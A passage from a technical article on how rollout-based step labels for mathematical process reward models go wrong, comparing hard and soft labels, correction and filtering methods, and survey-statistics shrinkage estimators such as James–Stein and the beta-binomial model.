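Ding and colleagues then trained PRMs on the corrected labels and tested them on ProcessBench. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first mistake in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a fully correct one. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8. The same base model scored 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels and 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Adding samples from two more completers raised SCAN's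 score to 59.1.

The average does not show a weakness on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM that scored 59.1 accepted only 47.8% of fully correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. The correction also leaves some false positives. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer, because it does not check those solutions step by step.

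### Discounting successes that repair the step

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues labelled the PRM800K test set with seven different completers and compared the hard labels with the human ones. Larger completers were not clearly more accurate. Three general-purpose Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, had accuracies of 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%, while four smaller models specialised in mathematics all scored between 64.6% and 66.5%.

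Xie and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts, which comes closest to separating the two errors. They report that the labels differed substantially from human judgement regardless of the number of rollouts or the completer's ability. This suggests that much of the error is systematic. For hard labels, however, disagreement could also stay steady because extra rollouts remove false zeros but let more wrong steps pass.

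Their first correction deals with repairs. Another language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly revises or contradicts the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This changes the quantity that the label estimates from p to

p − P(the rollout succeeds by repairing the step)

The value of 0.20 for 5x = 6x − 7 comes mostly from rollouts that fix the algebra. The new quantity would be close to 0, which is the right label for a wrong step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, label accuracy rose by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points for all seven completers, but it did not exceed 69.3%, so at least 30.7% of the labels were still wrong. The judge detects only explicit corrections, so it does not address wrong arguments that reach the right answer without being corrected, or correct steps that a weak completer cannot finish.

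The second correction happens during training. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the labels and use it to score the same steps. If a score differs from its label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process with progressively smaller thresholds. This can override a label that is wrong by chance and conflicts with the labels on similar steps. A mistake that the completer makes consistently is harder to remove, because the PRM is likely to learn the pattern and reproduce it in its scores.

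| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from 8 rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting repairs | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After discounting repairs and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

In the last column, the PRM chose one of 8 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model generated for each test problem. A majority vote over the 8 answers scored 75.8%, so even the final PRM barely improved on voting.

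In one example, a solution claimed that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the PRM trained after the first correction, which discounts repairs, scored it 42.6.

Relabelling improved the PRM, but apparently not mainly in the way Xie and colleagues intended. They meant it mainly to fix the labels of correct steps that had been marked "incorrect", which should lead the PRM to accept more correct solutions. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the share of correct solutions it accepted changed by between −0.7 and +6.2 points, while the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first mistake rose by 10 to 13 points.

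### Comparing rollouts with judges

A label can also come from a model or a person who reads the step and judges it directly. Such a label does not depend on whether a completer can finish the solution, though the judge can make mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, with 8 rollouts per step and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They compared the resulting PRMs with others trained on the Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K:

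| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Flawed right-answer solutions detected | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so they give the fairest comparison of labelling methods. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was better at finding mistakes but slightly worse at choosing solutions with the right answer. This result is expected if rollout labels measure something other than correctness. Both rollout labels and the best-of-8 test give full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test for *Math-Shepherd*, choosing among 256 solutions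 to each problem.

The comparison does not separate the two errors, because the rollout labels contain both and the study fixed n at 8. The clearest sign of systematic error is in the column for flawed solutions with right answers, since sampling error alone would not make a PRM accept faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues note that more rollouts would not eliminate false positives. They also tried a stricter cut-off for hard labels, raising the success rate that a step needed to count as correct, but the F1 score fell from 40.2 to 29.5 at the strictest setting. The harm of rejecting correct steps evidently outweighed any benefit from rejecting more wrong ones.

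Their solution is *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first mistake is. On the 860,000 solutions, the filter kept about 40%, and the resulting PRM scored 46.3. Training on the judge's labels for the full set gave 46.5, so the filter saved training time but didn't improve the score. But when the filter cut a set of 3 million solutions to 1.5 million, the score rose from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels and to 49.3 with soft labels. Training a PRM on the judge's labels alone at that scale would show how much the rollouts contributed.

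The error formula helps explain why hard labels gained so much more. For a correct step with p = 0.6 and 8 rollouts, the hard label is almost always "correct", so it is nearly free of both errors. The soft label averages 0.6 and keeps a systematic error of 0.4, even if the judge agrees that the step is correct. The main weakness of hard labels is that they mark wrong steps as correct, and the judge can catch many of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that fractional labels on fully correct steps make right and wrong steps harder to distinguish.

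Cleaning up the rollout labels can still help when a judge is used. Ding and colleagues applied consensus filtering with a different judge, QwQ-32B, to 100,000 samples with and without SCAN's correction. The ProcessBench score was 60.8 with the correction and 52.5 without it.

### Why shrinkage leaves the systematic error in place

Shrinkage replaces K/n with a weighted average of K/n and a target m, such as the parent value or the problem-level value. If K/n has weight w, the average gap between the new label and the step's correctness is

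w(p − c) + (1 − w)(m − c)

Both p and m are success rates of the same completer, so both depend on its strengths and weaknesses. The small model that is poor at algebra reaches 14 only 5% of the time from the correct first step, and it would do about as badly from the bare problem. Any weighted average of the two rates is therefore about 0.05, although the correct label is 1.

Shrinkage can increase a label's error when the completer repairs mistakes. The faulty step 5x = 6x − 7 has a soft label of 0.25 and a parent value of 0.80. Moving the label halfway toward the parent value gives 0.525, which is further from the correct label of 0. The same adjustment would help a correct step whose value was lower than its parent's, but it depends only on success rates, so it treats both cases the same way. At best, shrinkage recovers p exactly, which still leaves an error of (p − c)².

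A target can reduce the systematic error only if it contains information about the step that the completer's success rates lack, such as a judge's verdict. If a judge marked 5x = 6x − 7 as wrong, moving the step's label halfway toward that verdict would give 0.125 instead of 0.525.

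## What noisy labels do to the trained reward model

A reward model learns from very many labels, so an error in one label matters less than an error shared by many. Sampling error varies randomly from prefix to prefix, so most of it averages out during training when the labels are soft. With hard labels, it changes the value the model learns.

### Why errors in soft labels average out

The cross-entropy loss for a prefix with score s and label y is

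ℓ(s, y) = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

For a given score, log s and log(1 − s) are fixed numbers, so the loss is a linear function of the label. The average of a linear function is the function of the average. Over many possible batches of rollouts K/n averages p, and therefore

average of ℓ(s, K/n) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s) = ℓ(s, p)

This is the loss that exact labels would give. Its slope, (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), is zero at s = p, so the best score is p however many rollouts each label uses. The same is true of squared error, which Zhang and colleagues used for their soft labels, because its average is (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/n and the second term does not depend on s.

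The argument fails if the developer uses a label's value to decide how heavily to train on it. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), a study of reward models that measure how much each step helps, split prefixes by whether their observed success rate was below 0.5 and sampled equally from the two groups. If low labels are rarer, this gives a label that is low by chance more weight than one that is high by chance, and the best score for a prefix near the cut-off falls below p.

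A soft label also does not record how uncertain it is, since 4 successes in 8 and 16 in 32 both become 0.5. A label near 0.5 produces a weaker gradient only while the model's own score is also near 0.5, because the gradient on the log-odds scale is the score minus the label, s − y. If the score is 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.4, while a label of 1 gives only −0.1. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trained a PRM on soft labels for about 200,000 solutions, argues without this condition that uncertain labels near 0.5 naturally produce weaker gradients. Keeping the information about uncertainty requires training on the counts K and n, as with a model called BetaPRM.

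With a finite training set, some noise remains. A large enough network can lower its training loss further by memorising the labels, which moves the score of each training prefix from p to K/n and restores the full sampling error. Memorising usually takes repeated passes over the data. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li and colleagues made four passes over a random quarter of VisualPRM400K, and performance slipped late in training. They made only one pass in their other experiments, as did Peiyi Wang and colleagues when training their reward models.

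### What hard labels teach instead

The loss is linear in a hard label too, so the best score is again the average label. For a hard label, that average is the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The reward model is therefore trained to score a step with p = 0.1 as 0.57 with 8 rollouts, 0.81 with 16 and 0.97 with 32. More training data does not bring these values closer to 0.1.

The formula increases the differences between low step values and shrinks those between high ones. With 8 rollouts, steps with values of 0.02 and 0.10 get targets of 0.15 and 0.57, while steps with values of 0.50 and 0.95 get targets of 0.996 and almost exactly 1. This may help a model that only has to separate hopeless steps from the rest, but it removes most of the difference between two promising partial solutions when a model has to choose between them.

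*Rewarding Progress* uses the same formula to guide a beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a completer that gets K attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A hard label from n rollouts is thus a single trial of a completer that gets n attempts. The study trained its models on soft labels and applied the formula afterwards, so it could vary K without new rollouts. A developer who stores only hard labels can't do this, because K is fixed at the number of rollouts. The search used the change in the K-attempt success rate from step to step. With a small Gemma model, K = 4 worked best, and both K = 2 and K = 32 did worse. At K = 32 nearly every step has a rate close to 1, so the differences between steps disappear.

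In theory, a developer can recover p from a hard-label model's score s as 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). This works for low scores, but near 1 a small error in s produces a large error in p. With 8 rollouts, a score of 0.99 corresponds to p = 0.44 and a score of 0.999 to p = 0.58.

### How the network pools similar prefixes

Suppose 100 training prefixes all have p = 0.8 and the network gives them all the same score. The loss is lowest when that score is the average of their 100 labels. With 8 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of that average is 0.014, compared with 0.14 for one label. In a real network, prefixes with similar internal representations affect the weights in similar ways, so the label on one changes the scores of the others, even though the network doesn't sort prefixes into groups.

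Pooling introduces error when the prefixes have different values. The correct line 5x = 6x − 14 has a step value of 0.95, while 5x = 6x − 7, which differs only in the last number, has a step value of 0.20. If the network could not tell them apart, and 80% of its examples contained the correct line, it would score both at 0.80, which is also the value of their parent. Shrinking labels toward the parent value before training is therefore useful only if it improves on the averaging that the network may already do.

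### Many prefixes or many rollouts

Since the network pools information across prefixes, a developer with a fixed budget could label more prefixes with fewer rollouts on each. Survey statisticians make the same choice in *cluster sampling* when they decide how many households to visit and how many people to interview in each. People in the same household tend to resemble each other, so a second interview there adds less information than an interview in another household.

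For step labels, prefixes correspond to the households and rollouts to the interviews. Let μ be the average step value of a group of prefixes that the network scores alike.

1. The outcome of one rollout from a randomly chosen prefix has variance σ² = μ(1 − μ).
2. Two rollouts from the same prefix share its step value, so across the group their outcomes have a correlation ρ. It equals the variance of the step values divided by μ(1 − μ).
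3. The sum of n outcomes from one prefix has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs and each adds a covariance of ρσ².
4. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
5. The average of n rollouts from n different prefixes has variance σ²/n.

For estimating the group's average, n rollouts from one prefix are therefore worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

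independent ones. This doesn't contradict the binomial model, in which rollouts from a prefix with a known p are independent. The correlation arises because p differs between prefixes.

| Correlation ρ | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.2, 16 rollouts from one prefix are equivalent to four independent rollouts. Spread evenly, 1,600 rollouts are equivalent to 400 independent ones across 100 prefixes, 667 across 200 prefixes and 1,600 across 1,600 prefixes.

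Li and colleagues report two figures for VisualPRM400K that give a rough value of ρ for a real dataset: an average success rate of 0.857, and no successes in 16 rollouts for 3.57% of steps. If the step values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, these figures imply ρ of about 0.64. This is the correlation across all steps. It should be lower among prefixes that the network scores alike, because the network already separates many strong prefixes from weak ones using their text.

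So far, the calculation treats a new prefix as free. Suppose instead that each one costs as much as r rollouts before any rollouts start from it. A fixed budget then pays for fewer prefixes, and the variance is proportional to (r + n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. It is smallest at

n = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

Generating a solution takes little computation per prefix, because one solution supplies a prefix for every step. With about nine steps per solution and rollouts half a solution long on average, r is about 0.23, and for ρ = 0.2 the best n is one. Training on the prefix takes roughly three times as much computation as generating the step if the PRM and the completer are the same size. Including it raises r to about 0.9 and the best n to two. For 8 rollouts to be the best choice, a new prefix would have to take as many resources as 16 rollouts, and for 16 rollouts it would have to take as many as 64. This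 could happen if problems with checked answers were scarce, or if an expensive judge also had to read every solution.

With hard labels, it is better to use more rollouts per prefix, because n changes what the label means as well as how noisy it is. With one rollout, a correct step with p = 0.3 is labelled "incorrect" 70% of the time, and pooling would only teach the model to score such steps 0.3. With 8 rollouts, the step is labelled "incorrect" 6% of the time. Developers also can't rely on pooling when they need to trust individual labels, for example to find the first wrong step or discard bad solutions.

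### Experiments that vary the labels

*Rewarding Progress* varied the ratio of rollouts per prefix to the number of solutions that supplied the prefixes, at several dataset sizes, and measured how well the resulting model guided a beam search. More solutions worked better with small budgets, while more rollouts per prefix worked better with large ones. This may be because the network can distinguish finer groups of prefixes as the dataset grows, which lowers ρ within each group and, by the cost formula, raises the best n. New solutions to the same problems also increasingly repeat prefixes that the dataset already contains. The final setup used 20 rollouts per prefix and more than 300,000 labelled prefixes for each model to be scored.

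Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison one level up, with problems as the clusters and solutions as the observations. Each step simply took the result of its whole solution as its label. They kept the total close to 120,000 solutions and used the trained model to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem:

| Problems | Solutions per problem | Correct answers, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
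| 15,000 | 8 | 61.3% |
| 7,500 | 15 | 59.0% |
| 3,750 | 30 | 57.9% |

With all 15,000 problems, increasing the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 15 raised accuracy to 62.0%, but increasing it to 30 brought accuracy back down to 61.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on solutions that are too similar. Adding new problems clearly helped more than adding solutions to existing ones, as cluster sampling theory predicts, but the experiment did not vary the number of rollouts per prefix.

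Copying a solution's result to all its steps amounts to labelling each prefix with one rollout, as long as the completer wrote the solution. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared these copied labels, which need no extra rollouts, with labels from 8 rollouts. On MATH-500, with 128 candidate solutions per problem, their Qwen-based model reached 61.8% with the copied labels, 62.1% with hard labels from 8 rollouts and 62.4% with soft ones. With 512 candidates, the figures were 61.1%, 62.8% and 63.4%. Using 8 rollouts helped by at most 2.3 points, but only one of the model's two outputs used the labels being compared, which would reduce any difference.

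*Math-Shepherd* compared automatic labels with human judgments of 160 GSM8K steps, using varying numbers of rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The researchers suspected that false positives caused the decline, and these do become more common with more rollouts. With only 160 steps, though, the 86% figure has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

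Several teams have compared PRMs trained on hard and soft labels:

| Study | Test | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered labels | Correct answers, best of 8 | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered labels | ProcessBench F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers, best of 512 (MATH-500) | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Li and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B | F1 on human step labels | 65.1 | 61.5 |
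| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | F1 on human step labels | 65.6 | 62.2 |

*Math-Shepherd* also reports no substantial difference between hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the label type. Li and colleagues found the clearest gap, in a test against human judgments of whether each step was correct.

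Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the model fitting sampling noise in soft labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because each solution appeared only once in training and noise in soft labels averages out. Better calibration of one label can't explain the gap either. The hard-label target rises whenever p rises, so models that fit their targets perfectly would rank the steps identically, and the study tuned each model's cut-off separately. A likelier explanation is that the network can't fit everything, and the loss determines which differences in p it fits best. Soft labels train it to distinguish 0.7 from 0.9, a difference that is only weak evidence of correctness, while hard labels focus training on whether p is close to zero.

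*MM-PRM* (2025), a reward model for mathematics problems with images, uses soft labels because a cut-off can misjudge a sound step in a hard problem, where few rollouts succeed. This is a good argument against a high cut-off, but a weak one against labelling a step correct whenever any rollout succeeds. If each rollout from a sound step has a 0.1 chance of success, the soft label averages 0.1, while the hard label from 16 rollouts averages 0.81, much closer to the correct value of 1.

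In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs on 400,000 examples from each of three sources. A combination of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, filtered to steps on which several language models agreed, gave better results than either dataset alone. The combination was more varied and cleaner, so the experiment doesn't show which property helped.

### Choosing which labelled solutions to train on

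To find out how much of VisualPRM400K a developer needs, Li and colleagues trained models on random fractions of version 1.1, which has 565,096 solutions, using hard labels from 16 rollouts. Performance rose quickly as the amount of data increased, then levelled off. InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads text and images, scored 52.3 without this training, 63.3 when trained on a random 5% of the data, and 65.1 when trained on the full set.

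They argue that noisy gradients, rather than a shortage of data, limit training. They derive an upper bound on the model's excess loss with two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled steps, and the second to the square root of the number of training updates. Label noise increases the second term. The bound fits the experiment with four passes over a quarter of the data, where the number of updates stayed the same and performance fell moderately. But in a single pass, less data also means fewer updates, so both terms grow by the same factor and the bound cannot show which one matters more.

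Their noise model treats each label as the true answer flipped with probability η. In a logistic regression, let q be the probability that an ideal model gives to a step being correct. With clean labels, the average squared gradient at the ideal weights is proportional to q(1 − q). This measures how much the step can teach, and it is greatest for steps that the ideal model finds uncertain. With flipped labels it becomes

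(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η

If a step's clean label is positive with probability q and the reward model predicts q, its expected squared error is q(1 − q). For q = 0.95, flipping 10% of labels at random raises this error from 0.048 to 0.129, and the increase comes entirely from label noise. For q = 0.5, the error stays at 0.25.

The flip rate has to come from the success count. Li and colleagues call a step unreliable if its step value is below some threshold τ. They assume that step values follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k successes in 16 rollouts, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + 16 − k), and the chance that the step is unreliable is the part of that distribution below τ. They prove that this chance always falls as k rises. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and τ = 0.2, it works out as follows:

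| Successes in 16 rollouts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that p is below 0.2 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 24% | 4% | 0.3% |

All of these steps get the hard label "correct", although most of those with one or two successes have a low step value, either because the step is wrong or because the problem is hard. Li and colleagues link the two halves of the model loosely, using the chance in the table as an approximation for η. The factor 1 − 4η is negative when η exceeds 0.25, which happens in this example for steps with one, two or three successes, the steps the model is meant to describe.

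The theory suggests keeping solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on many successes. Li and colleagues score each solution as

(f(1 − f) + 0.05) × R

where f is the share of its steps labelled "correct" and R is the average success rate of those steps. If no step is labelled "correct", R is set to 1. A solution with four "correct" steps out of six and R = 0.85 scores 0.23. With R = 0.2 it would score only 0.054, barely more than the 0.05 of a solution in which every rollout from every step succeeded. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring solutions from each of the 38 sources in the dataset.

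| Share of solutions kept | InternVL, random | InternVL, selected | Qwen, random | Qwen, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

Training on the selected 10% matched training on the full dataset for InternVL, and the selected 25% did so for Qwen. Small differences in the table may be chance, since a random 15% scored 59.8 for Qwen, worse than a random 10%. The advantage over random selection is more reliable because it appears at every subset size and for both models. It also appeared when the reward model chose among 16 solutions. On MM-K12, a set of school mathematics problems with images, 41.0% of the answers chosen by the InternVL reward model were correct when it was trained on the selected 25%, against 39.0% for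 the full data and 39.4% for a random 25%.

Most of the gain seems to come from having more wrong steps to learn from. Only 7.67% of the solutions contain both labels. With InternVL, selecting a quarter of the data by taking those solutions first, regardless of their success rates, scored 64.7, compared with 63.4 for a random quarter and 65.5 for the full rule. Selecting by R alone scored 62.8, which is worse than random.

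Relabelling the doubtful steps worked less well than avoiding them. InternVL's score on the full dataset fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when Li and colleagues required at least two successes for a "correct" label, and to 63.0 when they required three. A stricter cut-off also lowered the scores of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained.

The rule saves training time but no rollouts, because a developer has to label every solution before scoring it. Labelling usually takes more compute than training, so a developer with no labels yet would save more by predicting which problems will produce mixed solutions.

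### Corrections for noisy labels

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, a developer can model how labels go wrong and adjust the training for it. Let α be the chance that a correct step gets the label "incorrect", and β the chance that a wrong step gets the label "correct". If a step is correct with probability c, given its text, the chance that its label is "correct" is

(1 − α)c + β(1 − c)

One standard correction, *forward correction*, puts the model's score through this formula before comparing it with the label, so the loss is lowest when the score equals c. The other, *backward correction*, replaces the label y with (y − β)/(1 − α − β). The new label has mean c, and because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the score that minimizes the expected loss is again c.

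Both corrections assume that α and β are known, that they add up to less than 1, and that α is the same for every correct step and β for every wrong one. Hard step labels badly violate the last assumption. With 8 rollouts, α is 0.4% for a correct step with p = 0.5 and 66% for one with p = 0.05, so using a single average α would overcorrect easy steps and undercorrect hard ones. Backward correction can also magnify noise. If every correct step had p = 0.3 and every wrong one p = 0.2, α would be 6% and β 83%. The corrected labels would be about 1.5 and −7.6, and their spread would be nine times that of the original labels.

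A developer who only wants to estimate p has an easier task, because the relation between p and the hard label depends only on n. Comparing the label with 1 − (1 − s)^n instead of with s makes p the best score, even in a dataset that mixes labels from 8 and 32 rollouts. This cannot recover the information lost by reducing the success count K to a hard label. A hard label from 8 rollouts retains 67% of K's Fisher information about p when p = 0.1, 21% when p = 0.3 and 3% when p = 0.5. Storing K avoids this loss and takes almost no extra space.

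Xie and colleagues replace a label with the model's own score when the two differ by too much, a correction that doesn't require knowing the noise rates. They argue that few errors remain after their first correction, which discounts repairs, so a large disagreement probably means the label is wrong. But nearly a third of the labels were still wrong after that first correction, judged against human labels.

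Whether the replacement helps depends on which label is more common among similar steps. With 8 rollouts per step, about 94% of correct steps with p = 0.3 get the label "correct". The model learns a score near 0.94 for these steps, and the replacement fixes the 6% that were false zeros. Among wrong steps with p = 0.2 whose repairs the judge failed to notice, about 83% get the label "correct", and the model learns a score near 0.83. If the threshold is below 0.83, the replacement overwrites the other 17%, which were the only right labels in the group. Ding and colleagues use problem-level values and consensus filtering uses a judge, so both draw on information from outside the group.

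## How shrinkage works and what small-area statistics adds

Several corrections for noisy step labels use information from outside the step, such as the completer's success rate on the whole problem. Survey statisticians do something similar when they estimate a county's average income from a handful of respondents. They move the survey estimate toward a more stable one, such as a prediction from tax records. Their methods for deciding how far to move it can be applied to rollouts with small changes, and their warnings about when the approach fails also apply.

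### Many counties, few respondents

A national survey may interview enough people to estimate average income reliably in every state, but only eight people in a particular county. Small-area estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (Pfeffermann, 2013) defines its subject as areas with small samples or no samples, and notes that governments rely on the results to allocate funds. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) gives the example of an early-1990s law in which the US Congress required new poverty estimates for counties and school districts at least every two years.

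The county's own average is unbiased but noisy. The state average is much steadier, but it ignores anything unusual about the county. Shrinkage averages the two, with more weight on the county's own figure when it rests on more respondents. The same idea applies to step labels:

| Small-area estimation | Step labels |
|---|---|
| County | Step |
| Respondent | Rollout |
| Survey average for the county | Success rate K/n |
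| True average for the county | Step value p |
| State or region | Problem |
| Tax and census records | Parent value, position of the step, a reward model's score |

The match is imperfect because each step of a solution builds on the one before, so neighbouring steps tend to have more similar values than two steps picked at random from the same problem.

### Stein's result

The theory goes back to a proof that Charles Stein published in 1956. Suppose a researcher measures several unknown quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same known variance V. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, another rule has a lower total expected squared error, whatever the true values are.

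In 1961 Stein and Willard James published a simple rule of this kind. The version that shrinks toward the average of the m measurements, ȳ, replaces each measurement y with

ȳ + (1 − (m − 3)V/S) × (y − ȳ)

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and ȳ. This version needs at least four quantities, because the average itself comes from the data.

The rule works because measurements are more spread out than the true values behind them. If the true values have variance A, the measurements have variance A + V on average. The fraction (m − 3)V/S estimates V/(A + V), the share of the variance that comes from noise. The rule reduces each measurement's distance from the average by that fraction. When the true values vary much more than the errors, the fraction is small and the rule changes the measurements very little.

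Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, presented the rule as a form of *empirical Bayes*. A Bayesian statistician specifies a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary, before seeing the data. In empirical Bayes, the statistician estimates that prior from the same measurements that the rule then shrinks.

Stein's result is consistent with the Cramér–Rao bound, which covers only unbiased estimates. It doesn't apply exactly to success counts, because their errors are not normal and their variance depends on p. Shrinkage can also increase the error for some individual quantities while lowering the total, so the case for using it on rollouts rests on the average error over many steps.

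### Two models for counties

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau adapted the James–Stein rule in 1979 to estimate income per person in places with fewer than 1,000 people. Their version allows the sampling variance to differ between places and shrinks each estimate toward a prediction instead of an overall average. According to Datta and Ghosh, the prediction used the income of the surrounding county, tax returns and housing data from the previous census.

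The *Fay–Herriot model* has two parts:

1. A place's survey average equals its true average plus a sampling error with variance ψ.
2. The true average equals the prediction plus a local effect with variance σ².

The best estimate is then

γ × (survey average) + (1 − γ) × (prediction), with γ = σ²/(σ² + ψ)

*Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (Rao and Rao, 2026) points out that the mean squared error (MSE) is exactly γψ if the prediction and both variances are known. For example, if ψ is three times σ², the survey average gets a weight of a quarter, and shrinkage removes three quarters of the MSE.

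The Fay–Herriot model works poorly with very small success counts because it assumes that ψ is known. For a step, ψ is p(1 − p)/n, and p is unknown. A developer who substitutes K/n for p gets ψ = 0 when every rollout fails, so γ is 1 and the label stays at 0, even though this is the label that most needs shrinking. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem by smoothing their variance estimates across areas before using them.

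Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, worked with individual observations instead of county averages. They wanted to estimate how much corn and soybeans farmers were growing in 12 Iowa counties. They had farmers' reports for a sample of land segments from a June 1978 survey, along with satellite data. Their *nested-error model* describes each report as

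prediction from the satellite data + county effect + segment error

All the segments in a county share its county effect, which has variance σ², while each segment has its own error, with variance σₑ². The average of n segment errors has variance σₑ²/n, so the county's own data get the weight

σ²/(σ² + σₑ²/n) = n/(n + σₑ²/σ²)

The ratio σₑ²/σ² is the *prior strength*, κ, measured in observations. The estimate for a county with exactly κ sampled segments gives equal weight to the county's own data and to the prediction. Battese and colleagues report that their estimates had considerably smaller standard errors than the traditional survey estimates.

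### The formula for success counts

Rollouts fit the nested-error structure, with each rollout scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the step values in some collection of steps have mean μ and variance σ². The shrunk label is

w × K/n + (1 − w) × μ

and the best weight w follows in four steps. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, give the same proof for the rate at which people who see an advertisement on Roblox, a gaming platform, go on to play the game.

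1. The label's error is w(K/n − p) + (1 − w)(μ − p). For any given p, the first part averages zero, so the two parts don't interact when squared.
2. The sampling variance of K/n is p(1 − p)/n. The average of p(1 − p) over the steps is μ − (μ² + σ²), or μ(1 − μ) − σ². Call this a.
3. The average squared error is therefore w²a/n + (1 − w)²σ².
4. This is smallest at w = σ²/(σ² + a/n) = n/(n + κ), where κ = a/σ² = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1.

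Substituting this weight gives

(K + κμ)/(n + κ)

The formula adds κ imaginary rollouts to the real ones and counts a fraction μ of the imaginary ones as successes. The estimate (K + 1)/(n + 2) is the special case with μ = 0.5 and κ = 2.

A Bayesian calculation leads to the same formula. If the prior for p is a beta distribution with parameters κμ and κ(1 − μ), its density is proportional to p^(κμ − 1) × (1 − p)^(κ(1 − μ) − 1). Multiplying by the binomial likelihood p^K × (1 − p)^(n − K) gives another beta distribution, with parameters K + κμ and n − K + κ(1 − μ), whose mean is the shrunk label. Statisticians call this the *beta-binomial model*. The first derivation doesn't assume a beta distribution, but the Bayesian one also gives a measure of uncertainty for each label.

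Labels with the same success rate shrink by different amounts if they rest on different numbers of rollouts. With μ = 0.6 and κ = 4, 1 success in 8 becomes 0.28, while 4 in 32 becomes 0.18. But if every step has the same n and the same target, shrinkage leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so it can't help a developer who blames the step with the lowest label choose a better one.

### Finding κ from the spread of the labels

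The developer can't observe σ² directly, because sampling error also spreads out the observed rates. The developer can estimate σ² by measuring the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the part due to sampling error.

Suppose a developer has labelled many steps with 16 rollouts each. The success rates average 0.6 and have a variance of 0.06.

1. The average of (K/n)² is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The average of (K/n)(1 − K/n) is therefore 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18.
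2. Dividing by n − 1 = 15 gives an unbiased estimate of the average sampling variance, 0.012.
3. The variance of the true step values is 0.06 − 0.012 = 0.048.
4. The prior strength is κ = 0.6 × 0.4/0.048 − 1 = 4.

A step with 3 successes in 16 then gets the label (3 + 4 × 0.6)/(16 + 4) = 0.27, up from 0.19. Other counts change as follows:

| Successes in 16 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
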